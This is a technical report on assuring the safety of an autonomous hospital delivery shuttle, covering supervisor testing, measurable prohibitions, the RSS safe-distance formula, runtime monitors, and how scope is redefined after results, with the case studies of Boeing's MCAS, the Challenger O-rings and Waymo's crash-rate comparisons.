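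People's behaviour may also change once they are used to the shuttle. Staff who have seen it stop a hundred times might start stepping out in front of it, and teenagers might do so for fun. The developers could count how often people cross within 5 m of the moving shuttle in the first and last weeks of the trial, and set a level at which they would reopen the hazard analysis. A sign about how to behave near the shuttle is a weak safeguard, because people who are ill, upset or late for an appointment will not read it.

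### Staffing the shuttle

The review could add these conditions to version 1.0. The figures are again invented.

| Subject | Condition | How the testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | One supervisor for one shuttle, with no other task while it is moving | Roster and control-room video, sampled from every shift |
| Vigilance | A break after at most two hours; no phone at the desk | The same video |
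| Response time | The supervisor answers a request within one minute | Unannounced drills, one per shift |
| Mode | The screen shows whether the shuttle is driving, waiting, unloading, asking for help or in fallback | Testers blank the screen during simulated runs and ask what the shuttle was doing |
| No answer | After one minute, the shuttle calls the duty porter, who reaches it within five minutes | The supervisor deliberately ignores some drills |

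Ten six-minute runs add up to only an hour of driving a day. The supervisor can do other work between runs, as long as that work stops before the next release. This is easier than watching a screen all night, but a busy hospital will be tempted to let the other work continue during runs.

The one-minute limit allows for slow answers. Suppose response times follow a long-tailed (lognormal) distribution with an average of 13 seconds, as in Coventry, and a standard deviation of 13 seconds. Half the answers would arrive within about 9 seconds, but one in twenty would take more than 36 seconds and one in eighty more than a minute. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one answer in twenty is late, the testers need 93 drills with at most one late answer. At three drills a day, that takes a month. They should spread the drills across all the supervisors, because 93 prompt answers from one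 person would be weak evidence about the others. If the drills keep people alert, the hospital has to continue them once the system is in service.

The shuttle should wait for an answer at a named stopping place, driving to one if the way is clear. If it can't reach one, it stays where it is with its brakes on until the porter arrives. It must not enter the stretch in front of the ambulance entrance until the way out is clear, so that it never has to ask for help there. If no one is named to fetch the shuttle, the job could fall to whoever is nearby. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that in many incidents with stalled driverless vehicles, emergency workers had to contact remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand.

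### Is the supervisor part of the system?

Some companies argue that their vehicles are safe without remote staff. In a letter to Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said that if nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and that it acts on advice only if it can do so safely. If the shuttle's developers could show the same, they could leave the supervisor out of the safety claim. They would have to test the shuttle with no answer, a late answer and a wrong answer.

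Remote assistants do sometimes give wrong answers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the car alone might have recorded the initial stop as a success, even though the car and the assistant together broke the law.

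The shuttle's supervisor releases each run and decides when it may set off again after a fallback, so the supervisor should be tested as part of the system. This affects who should sit at the desk during the trial. Suppose the shuttle needs a person's help in 2% of runs. If an expert mishandles 1% of those cases, 0.02% of all runs fail for this reason. If a tired night supervisor mishandles 20%, the failure rate is 0.4%, which is most of the hospital's 0.5% allowance. A 300-run trial would have about a 6% chance of including at least one such failure with the expert, and about a 70% chance with the night supervisor.

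Some direct evidence suggests that expertise changes how people supervise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and step in once per run when it needed help. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Early intervention can be safer, but in a trial it can also hide failures that the shuttle was about to make. The result is tentative because only five participants were experienced and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent.

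None of these groups closely resembles hospital shift workers. Jiang and colleagues recruited staff and doctoral students, and *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used 18 postgraduates and research staff aged 24 to 35. The experiments are useful for deciding what to test, but the evidence for the hospital's claim has to come from its own staff during their normal working hours.

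If the supervisor is part of the system, developers can specify a role instead of a person, so that a new employee does not create a new system and restart the count. The specification would fix the training, entry test, shift length and workload, and the trial would include a range of people who meet those conditions. BSI's guide Flex 1887 covers how to select, train and assess remote operators. A newly hired supervisor who passes the same entry test can take over without a new trial. If the hospital moves supervision to the security desk, where staff also answer the phones, the workload condition no longer holds and the developers need new evidence, even though they have not changed the shuttle.

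## How are forbidden actions and the safety envelope made measurable?

A rule such as "no phone at the desk" is easy to check, because anyone can look for a phone on the control-room video. "Never drive dangerously" is much harder to check, because two testers could watch the shuttle pass a wheelchair user at 15 km/h, disagree about whether that was dangerous, and find nothing in the log to settle it.

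Courts have the same trouble with the duty of care that human drivers owe other people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) notes that what counts as careful is open to interpretation and becomes clearer only gradually, as courts rule on past accidents. People also judge the same driving differently. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used 92 traffic scenes in which people had compared pairs of possible paths for a car. The median participant agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so a developer who wanted to excuse a bad run could probably find someone who thought it was acceptable.

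### From a prohibition to a check

To make a prohibition testable, developers have to state which measurements to look at, which values count as a breach, how long those values must last and what excuses them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, who worked at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, define the behaviour they want only through actions and outcomes that people can observe from outside the car. The limits themselves come from hazard analysis. Here are three prohibitions for the shuttle, with invented figures:

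| Prohibition | Breach | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| F-2: The shuttle must never move with a door open | The door switch reads "open" while the wheel speed is above 0.1 m/s, for at least 0.2 seconds | A porter is pushing the shuttle with its motor switched off |
| F-3: The shuttle must never stop in the ambulance entrance | Any part of the shuttle is inside the surveyed rectangle while its speed is below 0.1 m/s, for more than 3 seconds | Video shows that someone blocked its path after it entered, and it moves off within 5 seconds of the path clearing |
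| F-4: The shuttle must never set off after a fallback without a release | The shuttle moves more than 0.5 m from its stopping place, and the supervisor has not released it in the previous minute | None |

A program can run each check over the log and return yes or no. Chang and colleagues did this for 19 driving rules, most of which they wrote in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. Leaving out the 0.2 seconds, F-2 would be written as "globally, not (door open and speed above 0.1 m/s)", where "globally" means at every moment of the run. A similar program could search a software agent's log for a forbidden tool call.

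The details of these definitions affect the verdicts. F-2 has a minimum duration because a loose door switch can flicker when the shuttle crosses a bump. F-3 covers any part of the shuttle because a check on its centre point alone would let a 3 m vehicle stick out almost 1.5 m into the entrance. Chang and colleagues tried a similar change, checking whether a car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road. The preferred path changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the result in 171.

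Exceptions need the same precision and, where possible, independent evidence. If the shuttle's own cameras counted as evidence that somebody was in the way, a false detection would excuse the stop it caused. The testers therefore use separate video for F-3, and the exception does not apply if that video is missing.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how serious a breach was. Censi and colleagues consider a 45 km/h speed limit and find a score of 0 or 1 unhelpful for planning, because a car that has to exceed the limit then has no reason to do so only briefly. They prefer to score the time spent above the limit, possibly multiplied by the size of the excess. The shuttle's testers can treat any score above zero as a breach, and the developers can use the size of the score to help decide what to fix first.

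### When two rules conflict

A patient might walk in front of the shuttle as it crosses the ambulance entrance. The shuttle would have to stop to avoid hitting the patient, but F-3 forbids stopping there. The developers need to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

Censi and colleagues call a set of ranked rules a rulebook. In one of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line. With a complete ranking, an assessor compares two outcomes by finding the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. The outcome that violates that rule less is better, regardless of the lower-ranked rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) extends the method to rules of equal rank by comparing the worst violation at each level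 before moving to the next.

The shuttle's order could be:

1. Do not hit a person.
2. Do not block the ambulance entrance.
3. Complete the delivery.

This order is fairly uncontroversial, but others can be disputed. Censi and colleagues also describe a car that must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding at-fault collisions ranks highest, the car hits the object. Someone has to defend that choice, and Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation after public debate. The hospital should at least approve the order used for the shuttle.

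Developers also have many possible rule orders to choose from. Chang and colleagues put the number at more than 10³⁵ for their 19 rules, including orders that leave some rules tied or unranked. They narrowed the choice by sorting the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and ranking the groups. One fixed order matched people's preferences in about 81% of comparisons, and choosing a separate order for each scene raised this to about 86%. Choosing by scene is a sensible way to look for a better order, but if the shuttle's developers chose an order for each run after watching it, they could excuse many of the shuttle's failures.

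Ranking the rules does not settle how to score the run. If the patient steps out after the shuttle has entered the ambulance entrance, the exception to F-3 applies and the run can still be clean. If people were already blocking the way out, the run fails because the shuttle could have obeyed both rules by waiting outside. A shuttle that stops in the entrance after a sensor fault also fails the test, even though driving blind would have been worse.

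### A formula for a safe distance

"Keep a safe distance" is as vague as "never drive dangerously" until somebody defines the distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, did so as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care. For one car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is:

d_min = [v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)]₊

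The symbols mean:

- d_min: the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car;
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time;
- a_max,accel: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- a_min,brake: the least it brakes afterwards;
- a_max,brake: the hardest the front car might brake;
- [ ]₊: the value in the brackets, or zero if that value is negative.

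The formula adds the distances the rear car covers while responding and while braking, then subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. If the gap becomes too short, RSS requires a "proper response", in which the rear car must accelerate by no more than a_max,accel during the response time, then brake by at least a_min,brake until the gap is safe or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car doing this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

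For the shuttle approaching a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero and the last term disappears. At 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 1 m/s² during the response and braking of 3 m/s², the distance is:

5.56 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² + (5.56 + 0.5)² / (2 × 3) = 2.78 + 0.13 + 6.11 ≈ 9.0 m

Under RSS, a car is at fault for a short gap only if it then fails to respond properly, since another driver may have cut in. An obstacle that was there all along cannot cut in, so the shuttle's envelope can simply require that the gap never fall below d_min for the current speed. If somebody steps into the path closer than d_min, the testers check for the proper response instead.

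A log might contain three approaches at 20 km/h with gaps of 7.1, 7.8 and 8.5 m, all breaches of the 9.0 m safe distance. Somebody then points out that the shuttle has good brakes and proposes a braking rate of 5 m/s² instead of 3. The braking term shrinks from 6.11 m to 3.67 m, the safe distance falls to about 6.6 m, and all three breaches disappear, although neither the rule nor the formula has changed. The developers therefore have to freeze the parameters together with the formula.

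They also have to choose values that the shuttle can achieve. The earlier example assumed braking of only 2.5 m/s² on wet ground, which makes the distance 10.2 m, so the specification needs separate values for wet and dry ground. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow the parameters to vary with road conditions. With the assumed night-time detection range of 8 m, a shuttle driving at 20 km/h on dry ground would already be inside the 9.0 m limit when it detected a person. At 18 km/h the limit falls to 7.7 m, which is within the detection range. It is much better to discover this while choosing the parameters than during a trial.

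### What to assume about other people

Some of the parameters describe the autonomous vehicle itself, but a_max,brake is the hardest that the car ahead is assumed to brake. A very high value gives more protection against sudden braking, but it makes the vehicle keep such large gaps that it holds up traffic. With an infinite value, the vehicle would treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values.

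IEEE 2846, an engineering standard, lists the kinds of assumptions that developers need to make about other road users. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), they need to assume how hard a vehicle may brake when their car is following it, and how fast pedestrians move and respond when the car is approaching a crossing. The assumptions have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

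The overview gives most of these limits as symbols, so developers still have to find the numbers. IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation at the time. A German rule allows developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN rule for automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency. A companion guide from IEEE (2025) describes ways to choose and check these values.

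The choice makes a large difference at the shuttle's van bay, where the 2.5 m line is based on people stepping out at 1.5 m/s, an average walking speed at crossings in one of the studies IEEE collected. Another study recorded jaywalkers at up to 4.6 m/s, and the highest figure for a running pedestrian was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. While the shuttle stops from 10 km/h on wet ground, people moving at these two speeds would cover 7.4 m and 20 m. Planning for the higher speed would leave almost no room for vans, so the developers have to decide which running speeds are reasonably foreseeable.

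A developer can follow the standard and still build an unsafe vehicle. According to *WG*, its IEEE working group's page, the standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. It also sets no pass criteria for individual scenarios. A correct formula gives the wrong answer if the shuttle measures a 6 m gap as 10 m, so the testers have to measure the gap independently.

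### Margins around a limit

Drone operators define their safety envelope in layers, so that a small deviation does not immediately endanger anyone. The method comes from JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), guidance from an international group of aviation authorities.

In normal operation, the drone stays inside the flight geography, which includes some room for navigation errors. Entering the contingency volume around it is always abnormal, and the crew must follow a procedure to bring the drone back. A drone that flies beyond the contingency volume is out of control, and the crew may have to end the flight. The drone should then come down within the ground risk buffer, a strip of land around that volume.

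Slides from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explain how to size the contingency volume and the ground risk buffer. The contingency volume must cover the distance the drone flies during the reaction time and the manoeuvre that follows. A drone flying at 10 m/s with a one-second reaction and a three-second manoeuvre needs up to 40 m. A simple option for the ground risk buffer is to make it as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone flying at 50 m needs another 50 m.

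Operators fix these boundaries before they fly. *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from the UK aviation regulator, the CAA, requires applicants to supply coordinates and heights and explain how they calculated the sizes. The regulator therefore has a copy of the boundaries, which the operator cannot change without the regulator noticing. Boundaries drawn in advance can still be misleading. JARUS warns authorities to look out for applicants who include land they never intend to use so that they can change what counts as the surrounding area in the risk assessment.

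The shuttle's speed limit needs a margin too. If the brakes take half a second to act while the shuttle is accelerating at 1 m/s², it gains 0.5 m/s, or 1.8 km/h. To keep the shuttle below 20 km/h, the system has to trigger the brakes by 18.2 km/h. The developers could set the trigger at 18 km/h and have the shuttle normally drive just below that speed, which adds about 40 seconds to the six-minute run.

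### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can add a runtime monitor to act when the shuttle reaches the trigger. This separate program watches the system and hands control to a simpler, more trusted controller when the system gets too close to a limit. The driving software could act instead, but it may be the reason the shuttle is going too fast.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the design to 1998 work by Seto and others, who called it the Simplex architecture. In 2001, Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". The complex controller performs better, but engineers cannot fully verify it. They can show that the simple one works reliably, though it may only be able to slow down and stop.

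*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, applies the design to aircraft, mainly drones. The designer sets bounds that the system must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. The monitor checks the measurements continuously. If the system passes the threshold, a switch gives control to a recovery function, which tries to bring it back. The complex software may then take over again. In the US Air Force's system for preventing F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, for example, the pilot is the unverified "complex function", and an autopilot pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

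This protection exists only where the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can deal with it. ASTM expresses this as an intersection:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor works, D_RF is the set in which at least one recovery function works, and D_RTA is the set in which both work. A recovery function that can only brake would protect the shuttle along most of its route, but not in the ambulance entrance, where stopping is hazardous. The developers could add a second recovery function that creeps forward out of the entrance when the path is clear. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can handle such gaps by either adding the missing protection or prohibiting operation there.

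### Scoring an intervention

Suppose the monitor steps in on 12 of the shuttle's 300 runs and keeps the speed below 20 km/h every time. The developers could correctly report 300 clean runs for the whole shuttle, including the monitor, with an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1%. A sceptic could also correctly report that the driving software needed the monitor to step in on 4% of runs, with an upper limit of about 6.4%. The hospital is buying the whole shuttle, so the first rate matters to it, but it also has reason to worry about software that needs intervention so often.

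ASTM's definition supports the developers. Under it, the protected system fails only if it crosses the outer bounds, and a recovery inside them is normal. The 2017 edition, however, treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex software was performing badly. That passage appears in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, but is no longer in the standard. The current edition still advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for poor design.

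Twelve successful rescues are also weak evidence that the monitor is reliable. With no failures in 12 attempts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 22%. As with exits from the ODD, the testers need 59 successes in a row to lower that limit to 5%. They will have to cause most of these rescues deliberately, for example by feeding the driving software a false speed on a closed stretch of road.

The developers should settle the scoring before the trial. They could use these rules for speed:

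| What the independent speed log shows | Score |
|---|---|
| Speed stays below 18 km/h and the monitor does not act | Clean run |
| Speed passes 18 km/h and the monitor keeps it below 20 km/h | Clean run for the whole shuttle; the testers also count one intervention |
| Speed passes 20 km/h, whether or not the monitor acts | The test fails |
| Speed stays below 18 km/h but the monitor brakes | Needless stop |

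They could also allow interventions in at most six of the 300 runs. The shuttle with interventions in 12 runs would then fail, although it never broke the speed limit. This cap is partly a judgement, but it prevents the developers from treating the monitor as the shuttle's ordinary speed control.

### The cost of stopping too often

Tight limits cause needless stops. A cyclist could run into the back of a shuttle that brakes for no reason, and blood supplies could arrive late. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic. Chang and colleagues found a related problem in a scene where several pedestrians came close to a car. Their default rules favoured swerving to give the pedestrians more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course.

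False alarms add up because a monitor checks so often. At ten checks a second, a run of 6 minutes 40 seconds includes 4,000 checks. Even if only one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, about 4% of runs will include a needless stop, or roughly 12 in 300. The developers could require two alarms in a row before the shuttle brakes. This removes nearly all the needless stops if the errors are independent, but they may not be, since a raindrop on a lens could easily spoil several readings in a row.

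Waiting for the second alarm takes another 0.1 seconds, which increases the safe distance at 18 km/h from 7.7 m to 8.4 m, beyond the cameras' 8 m range at night. The shuttle would have to slow to 17 km/h after dark to bring the distance back to 7.7 m. The lower speed seems worth accepting to avoid some needless stops, but the developers have to recalculate the limits, not just make the monitor less sensitive.

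A shuttle could obey every prohibition by never leaving its bay, so availability needs its own pass criterion. Chang and colleagues include progress towards the destination as one of their 19 rules, using the operator "eventually", the counterpart of "globally". ASTM wants designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate. The usefulness target suggested earlier covers how often conditions allow a delivery, but the hospital also needs to know how often the shuttle completes one without stopping unnecessarily.

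The testers could require that no more than 5% of runs inside the ODD include a needless stop, meaning a stop for which the independent instruments and video show no cause. To show this with 95% confidence, they can accept at most eight such runs in 300. The single-alarm monitor would probably fail, since it would have about 12.

The shuttle must meet the safety and availability criteria separately. If it obeys every prohibition but has 12 runs with needless stops, the developers cannot raise the trigger to 19 km/h, replay the logs and claim that most of the stops would not have happened. The shuttle would have driven differently with that trigger, and nobody has tested whether it would have stayed below 20 km/h.

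## How does scope get redefined after the results, and what has it cost?

Replaying old logs with a new trigger is tempting because developers can get a better result from the same readings without falsifying any of them. There are five common ways to do this, and people can use most of them in good faith.

### Five ways to change the question

| Move | Example from the hospital shuttle | When it can be legitimate |
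|---|---|---|
| Calling a failure "outside the domain" | The shuttle skids on wet leaves, and the developers say the ODD never covered leaves | The specification already excluded leaves |
| Loosening a limit after breaches | The shuttle reaches 21 km/h on six runs, so the developers raise the limit to 22 km/h | The old limit was needlessly tight, and the new one applies only to new runs |
| Relabelling a forbidden act as acceptable | The shuttle moves with a door open, and the developers call it "repositioning" | The rule was badly worded, and the new wording applies only to new runs |
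| Carrying evidence over to a wider domain | The developers cite 300 clean campus runs in support of a route on a public road | Somebody argues in writing why the old runs still apply, and tests whatever is different |
| Changing the system while keeping its old evidence | New braking software inherits the old version's record | Somebody shows that the change cannot affect what the old runs tested |

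Excusing a failure, loosening a limit or relabelling an act changes the verdict on completed runs, so each is post hoc redefinition in the strict sense. The developers who widen the domain or change the system apply the old verdicts to something nobody tested. That is easier to do by accident, because a programmer who fixes a braking fault has probably improved the shuttle and may not think about the 300 runs that used the old brakes.

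Good faith makes little difference to the statistics. Dropping the rainy runs helps a bad shuttle pass just as much whether the testers are sincere or cheating.

Two of the best-documented cases concern conventional flight-control software in aviation and a rubber seal in spaceflight. In both, investigators obtained internal records that show how people justified each step at the time.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

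The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Two investigative reports cover it in detail. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

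Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only at higher speeds, when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. Airline flights do not normally meet these conditions. MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

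The extension also covered flight at 1g, the ordinary load in level flight. A false angle-of-attack reading was then enough to activate MCAS in level flight, which should not have been possible under the old conditions because the g-force would have been too low. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its system safety assessment or functional hazard assessment (an aviation form of hazard analysis) to reflect these changes. Some certification documents never described the low-speed extension. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough whether they still applied.

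The FAA did not require a new assessment either. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that an FAA spokesman told the *New York Times* that the change "did not affect the most critical phase of flight", which the agency considered to be higher cruise speeds, and that pilots often need larger control movements at lower speeds. This argument is reasonable when MCAS works as intended, but it does not cover a faulty sensor activating MCAS when the aircraft is nowhere near a stall. A repeated hazard analysis would have had to consider what 2.5 degrees could do in that case.

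Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation and assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds. The figure matches FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The redesign made the aircraft depend far more on the four-second assumption. Under the original limit, a single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees however slowly the pilot reacted, but under the new limit a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

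Boeing already had a reason to doubt that assumption. In November 2012, two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabilizer in a simulator while Boeing was assessing the hazards of MCAS. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. It also pointed out that test pilots, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, expect a fault and know which one is coming.

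Another warning came in June 2016, when a test pilot noticed that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A review meeting then considered what would happen if a sensor failed, and decided no redesign was necessary.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after false sensor data activated MCAS more than 20 times. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after four activations. All 346 people on the two aircraft died, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX.

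Boeing denies that it kept the redesign from regulators. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during flight tests. The committee's staff accept that some communications mentioned the change. But according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so the agency's technical staff did not recognise its implications. On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

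Boeing gave the function more power and a wider domain while parts of its safety argument still described the weaker version, although nobody rescored a failed test. Boeing says it informed the regulator of the change, but doing so does not establish that the old assessment still holds. The hospital shuttle's developers traced their speed limit beside the van bay to the hazard behind it. If Boeing had done the same for the 0.6-degree limit, anyone proposing 2.5 degrees would have come across the four-second assumption.

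### Seal erosion before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the design did not allow for any erosion of them. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (the Rogers Commission report, 1986) traces how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept that erosion.

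Engineers first found erosion after the second flight, in November 1981, when gas had removed 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) from a ring 0.28 inches (7.1 mm) thick. After erosion recurred in 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. The design had never permitted any erosion, but NASA now had a limit for it, obtained after the erosion had occurred.

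The new limit lasted until April 1985, when a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the backup ring began to erode too. NASA's booster managers responded with a formal constraint on launches, which they waived for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because people treated each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight. He also objected to the claim that the rings had a safety factor of three, which was based on gas having eroded them only a third of the way to failure. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong with the design or with the engineers' understanding of it.

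The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the joints below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. During the discussion, people compared the temperatures of flights on which the rings had been damaged and saw no clear pattern. They left out the flights without ring damage, which would have revealed that damage was more common at low temperatures. The rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

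If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but the pattern was still a serious warning. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch. NASA was therefore applying its evidence outside the operating domain it came from, as well as accepting damage that the design ruled out.

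In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of O-ring erosion the "normalization of deviance." In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. At each formal review they explained the latest damage, widened the range they considered acceptable, and started the next review from that wider range. Each step looked reasonable to them, and only outsiders later saw how far they had moved from the original design.

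Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Engineers had objected to the launch, and managers had used their authority to overrule them. Perrow's reading fits the final evening better, because the engineers' advice was explicit, but in the preceding years engineers as well as managers had supported flying with eroded rings, which fits Vaughan's account better.

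The two readings suggest different safeguards. A dated limit helps with gradual drift, because anyone can compare the current limit with the original. It does much less to stop a manager who can waive it, as happened with NASA's launch constraint. The hospital shuttle's developers therefore need someone who isn't responsible for the delivery schedule to decide on waivers.

### Crash rates for driverless cars

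Researchers who study driverless cars on public roads usually choose their analysis after the crashes have happened. They decide which crashes count, how to measure the amount of driving, and which human drivers and roads to use for comparison. Each of these decisions can change the result, even when it is defensible.

The newest independent mileage study, from July 2026, is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places over the same period, and found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

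The biggest choice was how to define a crash. A federal order requires companies to report driverless crashes with any property damage or injury, while human drivers report fewer than half of theirs to the police. IIHS therefore estimated which driverless crashes would normally be reportable, and kept 22% of the 736 in its data. Of the 89 it kept for Waymo, 64 happened in driverless operation, or about 1.3 per million miles. A 68% reduction implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles.

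If the filter removed the same share of Waymo's crashes as it did overall, the 64 that remained came from about 296 driverless crashes, or 5.9 per million miles. Had the researchers skipped the filter and compared that rate with the rate of police-reportable human crashes, Waymo would have looked 48% worse than human drivers instead of 68% better. That comparison would be unfair because it would count minor scrapes for Waymo but not for human drivers. The exclusion is right in principle, but the conclusion depends heavily on a judgement about which crashes people would have reported.

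The IIHS researchers probably did not invent the method to suit the result, because two of them, Teoh and Kidd, had sorted driverless crashes in a similar way in 2017. Another check is to try several versions of the filter. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this by varying its assumptions about which driverless and human crashes are police-reportable. But it compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot establish whether driverless cars crash less often.

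It is also easy to mismatch crash counts with exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. If the researchers had divided all 89 of Waymo's reportable crashes by its driverless miles, the reduction would have fallen to about 56%, because 25 of those crashes happened with a person supervising. The human crash rate can be mismatched too. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the national rate is about 1.8 times as high when researchers count vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would cut the apparent reduction to about 42%.

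Road type can also reverse a result. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. If a driverless fleet uses only city streets and has three crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 25% lower than the human rate on those streets but 20% higher than the human average. The fair comparison is the one on city streets. Waymo used human benchmarks for surface streets in an earlier version of its public safety data.

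A fair benchmark can also become outdated as a service grows. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a San Francisco example in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. During early testing, the service operated in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it moved into busier areas, and the expected human crash rate rose to more than 30% above that average. Comparing both periods with the county average would have overstated the service's safety in the early period and understated it in the later one.

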